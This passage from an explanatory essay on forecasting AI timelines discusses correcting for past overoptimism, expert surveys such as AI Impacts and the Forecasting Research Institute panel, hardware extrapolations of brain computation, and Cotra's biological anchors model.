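| Good, 1970 | 24 years | 56 years | 2.3 |
| Median of Michie's survey, 1972 | 50 years | 54 years | 1.1 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 24 years | 33 years | 1.4 |

A forecaster who corrects for Good's error will multiply the predicted time until AI arrives by at least four, but correcting for the error of Michie's respondents may hardly change it. Michie's respondents seem the better guide to an ordinary expert's error, because Michie asked them for their opinions, whereas Good's forecast is famous partly because it was bold.

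### Widening the distribution

Armstrong and Sotala recommended much greater uncertainty, which a forecaster can adopt without predicting a later date. Suppose a forecaster's median is 40 years away, with an 80% interval of 32 to 50 years. The forecaster decides that this is overconfident and widens the interval to a factor of three on either side of the same median, or about 13 to 120 years. If the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed, the probability of arrival within 50 years falls from 90% to 60%, but the probability of arrival within 25 years rises from less than 1% to 29%.

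Overconfidence is different from overoptimism, and correcting for it can lead a cautious forecaster to expect superintelligence sooner. If the early predictions mainly show that nobody can predict precisely when AI will arrive, they are a reason to doubt a confident forecast of "not before 2060" as well as a confident forecast of "by 2035".

### Trusting detailed arguments less

Simon and his colleagues had reasons for their optimism. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would capture the core of human thought, and they could see chess programs improving. The argument was plausible but contained a mistake. Forecasters who suspect that today's arguments contain similar hidden mistakes can give them less weight and move their forecasts towards a base-rate estimate.

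Suppose a detailed argument for human-level AI gives probabilities of 82%, 97% and nearly 100% for 25, 50 and 1,000 years, and the base-rate estimate gives 6%, 12% and 73%. With 60% of the weight on the argument, the 25-year credence is (0.60 × 82%) + (0.40 × 6%), or about 52%. The 50-year and 1,000-year credences are 63% and 89%. Unlike stretching, this correction noticeably lowers the 1,000-year figure, because the base-rate estimate includes the possibility that the problem might take more than a thousand years to solve.

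How much to discount a forecast for past overoptimism should depend on the argument behind it. Armstrong and Sotala separate work that needs only effort and money from work that needs new ideas. People can predict effort fairly well, but they can seldom predict when someone will have a new idea. A forecast that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed is sound only if no new ideas are needed, and predictors often failed to address this. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from case studies that models do better than expert judgement. A vague feeling that AI is close therefore deserves a larger discount than a model whose assumptions others can check.

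Good criticism was sometimes available at the time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods then in use. Muehlhauser expected to find the critique poor but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. The AI community hardly responded. Muehlhauser admits he can't be sure he would have been persuaded in 1965. Still, the example suggests looking for the weak step in a particular argument before discounting all arguments equally.

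### Have recent forecasts been too early or too late?

All three corrections respond to mistakes made mostly before 1980. More recent forecasts allow a test of whether optimism is still the usual error.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the milestone forecasts from the first two AI Impacts surveys. In 2016, 352 experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay. Six came earlier than the median forecast and six later, counting overdue milestones as later. In 2022, a new group answered the same questions. By the time Alexander graded their forecasts, nine milestones had been achieved earlier than the median forecast and none later. The experts had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

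The score of nine to nil exaggerates the experts' caution. Their median dates were all 2024 or later, and Alexander graded them before 2024, so none could yet have proved too early. Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the experts answered, and some respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question. Eight surprises are still too many, because if each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of coming that soon, only about three would have done so. However, the surprises were not independent, since ChatGPT alone achieved five of the milestones three months after the survey closed.

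Alexander noticed that the typical forecast date had moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. The experts seem to have been halfway between naming a fixed date and naming a fixed number of years away. A few dates moved much earlier. The median for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, for example, moved from 2066 to 2037.

Short-range forecasts of AI test scores have been both too high and too low. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI systems to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but the systems reached 33%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluated a survey in which half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and found that their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This accuracy is weak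 support for the 2030 date, because test scores may follow the same trend for years without AI reaching human level.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes AI development month by month until superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Their own follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), is the most detailed test of a bold forecast. It compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

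| Measure | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power. The AI Futures Project also found that AI had sped up software research less than the scenario predicted. Project members later said this grade was arguably too harsh, because their estimate for early 2025, the starting point, had been too high.

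At 65% of the forecast pace, every interval takes 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as long. The scenario's final stage, from automated programming to superintelligence, then moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is the same correction as doubling a median, but the factor comes from measuring this forecast rather than from the failures of the 1960s. The correction still assumes that the measures advance at the same rate as whatever matters for superintelligence.

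A grade of 65% does not show that the forecasters' own medians were too early. Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that several members of the team had later medians and that readers might think of the scenario as 80th-percentile fast. If so, the team should have expected about an 80% chance that actual progress would be slower than the scenario.

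The same people have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. They lengthened them during 2025, but in April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the project's forecasts slightly again. In November the project headed its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved much earlier. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median for AGI as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020.

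These results give little reason to at least double the timeline in every modern forecast. They also give no reason to shorten all forecasts, because they cover only a few years and mostly concern programming.

### Predictions missing from the record

Any list of past predictions overrepresents bold ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* observes that people tend to say what they think others don't already believe, and hardly anyone writes an article saying that AI is not coming soon. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates about a decade later. Researchers may also enter the field because they are optimistic about it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that surveying an especially optimistic group can make the median predicted date around two decades earlier.

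A forecaster can correct for these effects by asking who made a prediction and why. If a forecaster adds ten years to a 20-year median because it comes from a public statement, the probability of superintelligent AI within 25 years falls from 58% to 44%. The same adjustment would be wrong for an anonymous survey of a whole field.

The record of failed predictions also overrepresents short-range ones, because they can be tested sooner. A prediction of AI by 1980 could fail in 1980, but one made that year for 2080 can't be shown to be too early until 2080, though it would prove too late if AI arrived first. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters in a tournament on existential risk, who were chosen for their success with short-range questions, gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. If AGI does not arrive by then, they will have waited more than forty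 years for the credit, while any failed prediction of AI by 2027 will count against the optimists almost at once.

Anthropic's official forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. If the forecast fails, people will probably remember it as another example of the field's overoptimism and forget that others in the field doubted it.

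### Counting the same failures twice

Good's 1962 prediction failed because no such machine existed by 1978. The base-rate estimate already includes each of those sixteen years as a year without success. Lowering the base-rate figure of 6% for 2051 because Good and Simon were wrong would count the same years twice.

The old predictions also show that intelligent people with detailed reasons could be badly wrong, which bears on how much weight such reasons deserve. The blended forecast above gives 60% of the weight to the argument and 40% to the base rate. A forecaster who has already reduced the argument's weight because of these failures should not also double the argument's waiting time because of them. Doing both would lower the 25-year credence from 52% to 37%. Both corrections would be justified if they rested on different evidence, for example if the longer waiting time came from measuring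 how far recent progress had fallen behind the argument's predictions.

Double counting is harder to detect in expert opinion, because the experts know the history too. Muehlhauser notes that AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior scientists warned colleagues about inflated expectations. A researcher who says "thirty years" today may have first thought of fifteen and doubled it with Herbert Simon's overoptimistic predictions in mind. Unless a survey asks respondents how they arrived at their dates, a forecaster can't tell how much they have already corrected for past overoptimism.

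## Using surveys of expert opinion

In a survey, a large group of researchers answer the same question. Most of them would never have published a date, so bold predictions make up a smaller share of survey answers than of published forecasts. The answers still depend heavily on the question's wording, and few surveys include a question about superintelligence itself.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

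AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, initially two conferences and, since 2023, five conferences and a journal. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 authors and received 2,778 responses. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about dangerous AI. They also offered each respondent $50 for an estimated 16 minutes' work.

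The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to give either probabilities for fixed periods (the fixed-year form) or waiting times for fixed probabilities (the fixed-probability form). For HLMI, the longest fixed period was 40 years instead of the usual 50. An earlier survey had used 40 by mistake, and the designers kept it so that they could compare results. The researchers discarded answers in which the probability fell as the period grew longer, a mistake that about 200 of some 2,750 people made at least once.

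The gamma curve fitted to each person's answers has only two adjustable numbers, its shape and scale, so it usually passes near the three points rather than exactly through them. Averaging the curves also affects the result. If one person's curve gives 90% by 2051 and the curves of nine others give 20%, the average is 27%, although the median is 20%. The survey's "50% date" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the typical respondent's own date.

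The form of the question strongly affects the forecasts. In 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away among respondents given the fixed-probability form and 34 years away among those given the fixed-year form. Assuming a constant hazard, those medians imply a 68% and a 43% chance of HLMI by 2051, respectively. The survey assigned the forms at random, so the gap must come almost entirely from the wording. Earlier surveys showed the same pattern. Neither form is obviously better, and the published date combines answers to both.

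### The dates since 2016

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The figures for the latest survey come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, which covered the results after AI Impacts published them in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's HLMI date as 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060.

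The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years after 2016, then moved about 13 years earlier between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The new venues do not explain the jump, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original conferences and the four added venues gave HLMI dates only about three months apart. The date for full automation has been less steady, moving 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

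*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey in which 296 researchers put the 50% date for its easier version of HLMI at 2060. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 put the 50% date for human-level machines between 2040 and 2050. That survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it came before modern language models and some of its respondents were attending conferences on AGI, where optimists are common. Its dates are close to the latest AI Impacts figure, but they were about 30 years away at the time.

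### Every task by 2042, every job by 2098

The main difficulty with the 2024 survey is the gap between its last two dates. Researchers from the same pool put the chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2051 above 50%, but the chance that machines will be able to do every job by then below 50%. The same is true for 2076.

A constant hazard turns these dates into rough probabilities. It fits the 2023 survey well, where the medians were 24 and 93 years away. A constant hazard with those medians gives HLMI an 11% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, and the survey's own curves reached 10% in those two years. The 2024 medians, 18 and 74 years away, give these results:

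| Question | By 2051 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 65% | 86% |
| Full automation of labour | 22% | 39% |

The figures for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are probably too high, especially for 2076, because they assume a constant hazard, and averaging the probability curves of people who disagree produces a longer tail than that. Even so, the 25-year probability changes by around 40 percentage points depending on which of two nearly equivalent questions a forecaster uses.

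Respondents also put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before full automation of labor, which is the wrong order. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, meant "task" to include whole occupations. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that HLMI should then come no earlier than full automation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, while the world stays normal for several generations.

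Confusion between feasibility and adoption may help explain the gap. Only the HLMI question assumed undisrupted science, but this difference can't explain much of the gap. Even if disruption made automation impossible, respondents would have to put the probability of serious disruption at about two-thirds to bring the figure for 2051 down from 65% to 22%, and hardly anyone thinks disruption is that likely.

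The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Respondents gave dates for four particular occupations, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The question about full automation came right after that. In 2023 the most common choices were computing and mathematical jobs, then science jobs. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate, which may well be their own, will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" without going through examples.

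Other answers in the 2023 survey support this explanation. Respondents gave later 50% dates for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics and for automating AI research than for HLMI, although HLMI would require machines to do both. So either their HLMI date is too early or their dates for these tasks are too late.

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance AI had covered in their own area since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a third estimate, a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. But the last few areas could take much longer than the typical one, and both HLMI and full automation require human-level performance in every area.

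A forecaster could also combine the two questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers and summarises them as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A straight line between those points gives 23% by 2051 and 51% by 2076. Averaging constant-hazard estimates for the two 2023 questions instead gives about 37% by 2051, so the method of fitting and combining the answers presumably matters nearly as much as the answers.

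### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

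The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

It would be a mistake to read this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". The year depends on an event that the experts think has a 20% chance of not happening this century. To remove the condition, multiply:

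P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050 given before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Drawing straight lines between the points gives about 41% by 2051 and 66% by 2076. This puts the panel's unconditional median at about 2058, eight years after the headline year.

These figures are only approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. For example, three experts might give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The experts' own probabilities for 2050 are 12%, 40% and 86%, so their median is also 40%. If the experts' conditional chances were instead 50%, 90% and 20%, the two medians would stay the same, but the probabilities for 2050 would be 30%, 72%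 and 19%, with a median of 30%. If they were 90%, 20% and 50%, the median for 2050 would be 48%.

The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking a median. Without those individual results, 40% is still a sensible estimate, because people who doubt that AGI will arrive this century probably also expect it to come late in the century if it does.

The panel's question also concerns agreement that AGI exists, which could come some years after AGI itself. A system that a company used only internally would not count, nor would one that cost ten times as much as a person. The panel's dates are therefore somewhat late as forecasts of when human-level AI will first exist. Agreement could also come too early if an impressive system persuaded most panellists before it met the definition.

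The panel's target looks easier than HLMI because it excludes physical work and allows a higher price. Yet the panel puts it well after 2042, the AI Impacts respondents' date for HLMI. Some of the difference arises because the panel's target must be commercially available. The rest probably comes from who was surveyed and how the questions were worded.

### Superforecasters, Metaculus and a small poll

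The superforecasters on the same panel also gave a median probability of 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median year of 2047. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2047. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. The two groups had different members and used different definitions, so comparing them does not show how much any individual's forecast changed. But both groups thought AGI likely by 2100, so it is hard to cite superforecasters as firm sceptics about AGI this century.

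On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median year forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In July 2026, the site's list of questions showed October 2032. Metaculus forecasters expect such a system much earlier than the experts in either survey. They choose to answer questions about AGI, and they may expect a system to pass the tests in the question's rules before it can do nearly all cognitive work.

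In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 63% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 81% chance by 2100. The 2100 figure is close to the expert panel's 80%, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether human-level AI will arrive in the first or second half of the century. That disagreement matters much more for a forecast for 2051 than for one for 2076.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online about superintelligence in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9% thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. The small share in the last group suggests a much higher probability of superintelligence by 2051 than the larger surveys imply. But the sample is small, and the poll's definition requires a system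 to far surpass the best experts only across "a wide range" of intellectual fields.

About two-thirds of the poll's respondents thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years, and 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. They may have expected the breakthrough very soon, but some may not have compared their two answers.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

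Critics often object to the AI Impacts surveys' low response rates. In *FAQ*, a reply to criticisms of the method, Grace answers that the 15% rate in 2023 was normal or high for a survey of this kind. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, similar in size, had a 4% response rate. The 10% rate for 2024 is ordinary by the same standard.

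A survey with an ordinary response rate can still give a biased result if the people who don't reply think differently from those who do. For example, if the 15% who reply give HLMI a 60% chance by 2051 and the other 85% would have given it 45%, the figure for the whole field is about 47%.

Grace and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing samples of people who had and hadn't responded in 2023. Workers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI dates. But people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others, and researchers in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. Adjusting for this lower response rate moves the average date earlier by less than a year.

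Another worry is that people already fascinated by advanced AI are more likely to take the survey. Grace thinks this is probably true of AI safety researchers, but says there are too few of them to matter much. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit after seeing the questions. Grace also denies that the survey was designed to please its funders. Much of the money was used to pay respondents, in order to reduce bias.

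According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies. The survey finds people through their publications, and those companies now publish less at the venues it uses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by automating its own research, so including more company researchers would probably make the survey's dates earlier. Those dates would not necessarily be more accurate. Company researchers know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, but they also chose to join companies that are trying to build AGI and may gain financially from optimism.

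### Do AI researchers know when AI will arrive?

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, and that specialists in a subject often forecast badly. Calling them "experts" can therefore wrongly suggest that they are especially good at predicting the date. The 7.6% figure also means that most respondents had not studied the question closely. They answered it as part of a survey that took about 16 minutes.

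Grace concedes that the answers are inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of policymakers. Grace also argues that a group average can be fairly accurate even when most of the group's members are not. The first argument is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't show how much a forecaster should trust the result.

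The second defence works only if the errors differ from person to person. Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error, n the number of experts and ρ the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the experts' errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and the average forecast of 1,580 experts is far more accurate than one expert's forecast. But AI researchers read the same papers, watch the same demonstrations and share many assumptions, so their errors are probably correlated. If ρ is 0.2, the average of 1,580 experts is only as accurate as the average of five independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but surveying another thousand researchers from the same conferences would hardly improve the estimate.

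The experts also disagree too widely for more than a few of them to be close to the truth. Sarma and colleagues cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, where a quarter of the experts gave about an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematical problems. Another quarter gave only a 30% chance. Since these experts could read the same public evidence, much of their disagreement must come from how they interpret it.

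### Old answers and changed minds

Respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey answered in December 2024, two years before the forecast periods used here begin. The forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier between the last two surveys, which were 14 months apart. A forecaster who extended that trend would expect the date to reach about 2034 by the end of 2026.

Extending the trend this way is risky. If respondents could foresee that new evidence would bring their date down to 2034, they should have said 2034 already. Groups revise their views slowly, so some further movement toward earlier dates is plausible, but newer forecasts show no sign of a shift that large. The expert panel gave later dates in spring 2026, and the Metaculus median date became about a year later between 2025 and July 2026.

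AI Impacts also surveys a new set of people each time, so some of the change could come from differences in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute has a better test of whether opinions changed, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, about nine months apart. They forecast AI's overall effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

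The same people answered both times, so they did change their minds. The averages rose only slightly, but some individual forecasts moved much more, in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Experts probably revise their AGI dates in similar ways, although this question did not ask for a date. An individual expert's date could easily have been different a few months earlier, and a shift of two or three years in a group's median is weak evidence of anything.

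### How far to defer

A forecaster with no specialist knowledge should rely heavily on the surveys, since their own first impression is unlikely to be better than the average of many researchers' impressions. The panel's 41% by 2051 and 66% by 2076 are reasonable starting figures for human-level AI. They are recent, they come from a clearly defined question, and they lie between the two AI Impacts answers, whose simple averages are 43% and 62%. The panel's figures are close to those averages partly by luck, because the surveys asked different questions of different people. Quoting only the HLMI date or only the date for full automation skews the forecast, because the two questions got different answers.

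If superintelligence takes ten years longer than human-level AI, the panel's figures fall to about 24% and 61%. The 2051 figure falls much more than the later one because the panel thinks human-level AI is especially likely to arrive in the 2040s.

Someone who has studied the subject can depart further from the surveys, but should be able to name what the respondents missed. A major result that appeared after they answered is a good reason to depart. A general feeling that academics are too cautious, or that the field is caught up in hype, is a much weaker one. Researchers' answers already reflect what they know about the history of AI, the growth of computing power and recent progress, so a forecaster who defers to the surveys shouldn't add them at full strength to every other argument. Suppose a forecaster's own model gives human-level AI a 70% chance by 2051. Giving the model and the panel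 equal weight produces about 55%. If the model rests on the same trends that persuaded the panel, the two estimates are less independent than they seem, and the forecaster should stay fairly unsure of the result.

Surveys are less informative about 2076. In the AI Impacts survey, the fixed-year form of the HLMI question stopped at 40 years, so the curves for half the respondents are extrapolations by 2076. The panel's 66% is an interpolation between its answers for 2065 and 2100. On the panel's figures, the probability for 2076 should lie between 60% and 80%, but the published results don't narrow that range.

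For 3026, the surveys give little more than a minimum probability. Someone who accepts the panel's 80% before 2100 must give human-level AI at least 80% within 1,000 years. The remaining 20% covers both people who expect it in the 22nd century and people who expect it much later or never, and the published figures do not separate them. The AI Impacts curves do not help either, because they always rise towards 100%. The researchers entered "never" as 100 million years so that they could fit a curve.

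## Extrapolating computer hardware

Computers have always grown faster and cheaper, and a forecaster can use that trend directly instead of relying on experts who know about it. In the classic argument, the forecaster estimates how many operations per second the human brain performs, projects when an affordable computer will match it, and assumes that the right software will follow within some number of years. The hardware projections were accurate, but the software took longer than expected.

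### How fast is a brain?

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

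10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

Scaling by size is doubtful. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons gives only 10^12 instructions per second. Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

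Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 as his lower figure. For his higher figure, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10^17, and rounded the result to 10^17. He thought the true requirement could be much lower because large groups of neurons often fire together and so duplicate one another's work.

Joe Carlsmith compared several such methods in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second below 10%.

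| Estimate | Operations per second | Hardware that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | One $2,000 graphics card from 2025 (Nvidia's RTX 5090) |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | One data-centre chip from 2022 (Nvidia's H100) |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10^17 | About a hundred H100s |
| Carlsmith, almost certainly enough | 10^21 | About a million H100s |

These comparisons are rough, because a chip performs more operations when it works with less precise numbers. Still, Moravec predicted that a machine costing $1,000 in 1998 dollars (about $2,000 today) would reach 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. His memory forecast has fared worse. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the graphics card's 32 gigabytes.

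### The hardware came on time

Bostrom calculated his dates by assuming that supercomputer speed would keep doubling. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^14 takes about six doublings, and reaching 10^17 about sixteen. Assuming a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 by 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018.

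For the software, Bostrom made a "wild guess" that in about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, so he presented a case for its arrival in the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only outlined a case, and gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance.

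Software already lags hardware by at least 21 years if the brain's figure is 10^14, or 8 years if it is 10^17. The lag may be somewhat shorter in practice, because the owners of the first machines used them for other work. Moravec saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available.

Slow hardware also explains some of the earlier failures. Moravec noted that advanced AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second for several decades, roughly the power of an insect's brain, because AI budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Researchers went from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. If human-level AI needs anything like 10^14 operations per second, those programs could not have succeeded, so their failure is weak evidence of what researchers can do with enough computing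 power, and the years since 2005 are a better test.

### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer fast enough to run a mind may still be far too slow to train one. Training a modern AI system means adjusting it over an enormous number of examples, which takes much more computation than running the finished system. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the total computation needed to train transformative AI. Nobody knew that total, so she used several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

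| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network | Training a brain-sized network on short, medium or long tasks | 65% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

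She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

A simplified version of the neural-network anchor shows how the calculation works. Let F be the brain's FLOP per second, H the length in seconds of each task the system practises, and D the number of practice examples. Ignoring the extra work of adjusting the network after each example, which roughly triples the total,

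training computation = F × H × D

With Carlsmith's 10^15 for F, one hour for H and ten trillion examples for D, the requirement is 10^15 × 3,600 × 10^13, or 3.6 × 10^31 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the requirement was about 360 million times as large.

Developers can close that gap by using more computation or by finding methods that need less. Effective computation combines the two. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year and better methods make it 1.3 times as productive, effective computation grows 4.7-fold. If R is the requirement, C the starting amount and g the yearly growth factor, the time needed is

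t = log(R/C) / log(g)

Reaching the hour-long anchor then takes 8.56/0.67, or about 13 years, from 2020. The table also includes a case in which methods improve threefold a year, which raises g to about 10.7.

| Length of task | Training computation | Date if g is 4.7 | Date if g is 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10^28 FLOP | 2027 | 2025 |
| One hour | 3.6 × 10^31 FLOP | 2033 | 2028 |
| One year | 3 × 10^35 FLOP | 2039 | 2032 |

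Cotra's full model replaced each fixed requirement with a range, because the inputs could be wrong by factors of thousands. For each year, it multiplied each anchor's weight by the probability that someone could afford its requirement by then, and added the products. It also assumed slower growth than the table does. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's account of the report, gives the model's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

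### What has changed since 2020

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median about ten years earlier, to 2040, with a 35% probability by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought a system would only have to automate most AI research, rather than do nearly everything a remote worker can, because the resulting systems could soon help automate the rest of science. She also came to think that such a system might not need training on long tasks. Slow commercial use of language models moved her estimate slightly later. In 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt much too conservative.

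The largest error in the 2020 model was its estimate of how fast methods improve. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the model's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well, but she expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency roughly tripled each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a halving every two or three years instead, because she thought a transformative system would be harder to improve than a program with a simple test. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains.

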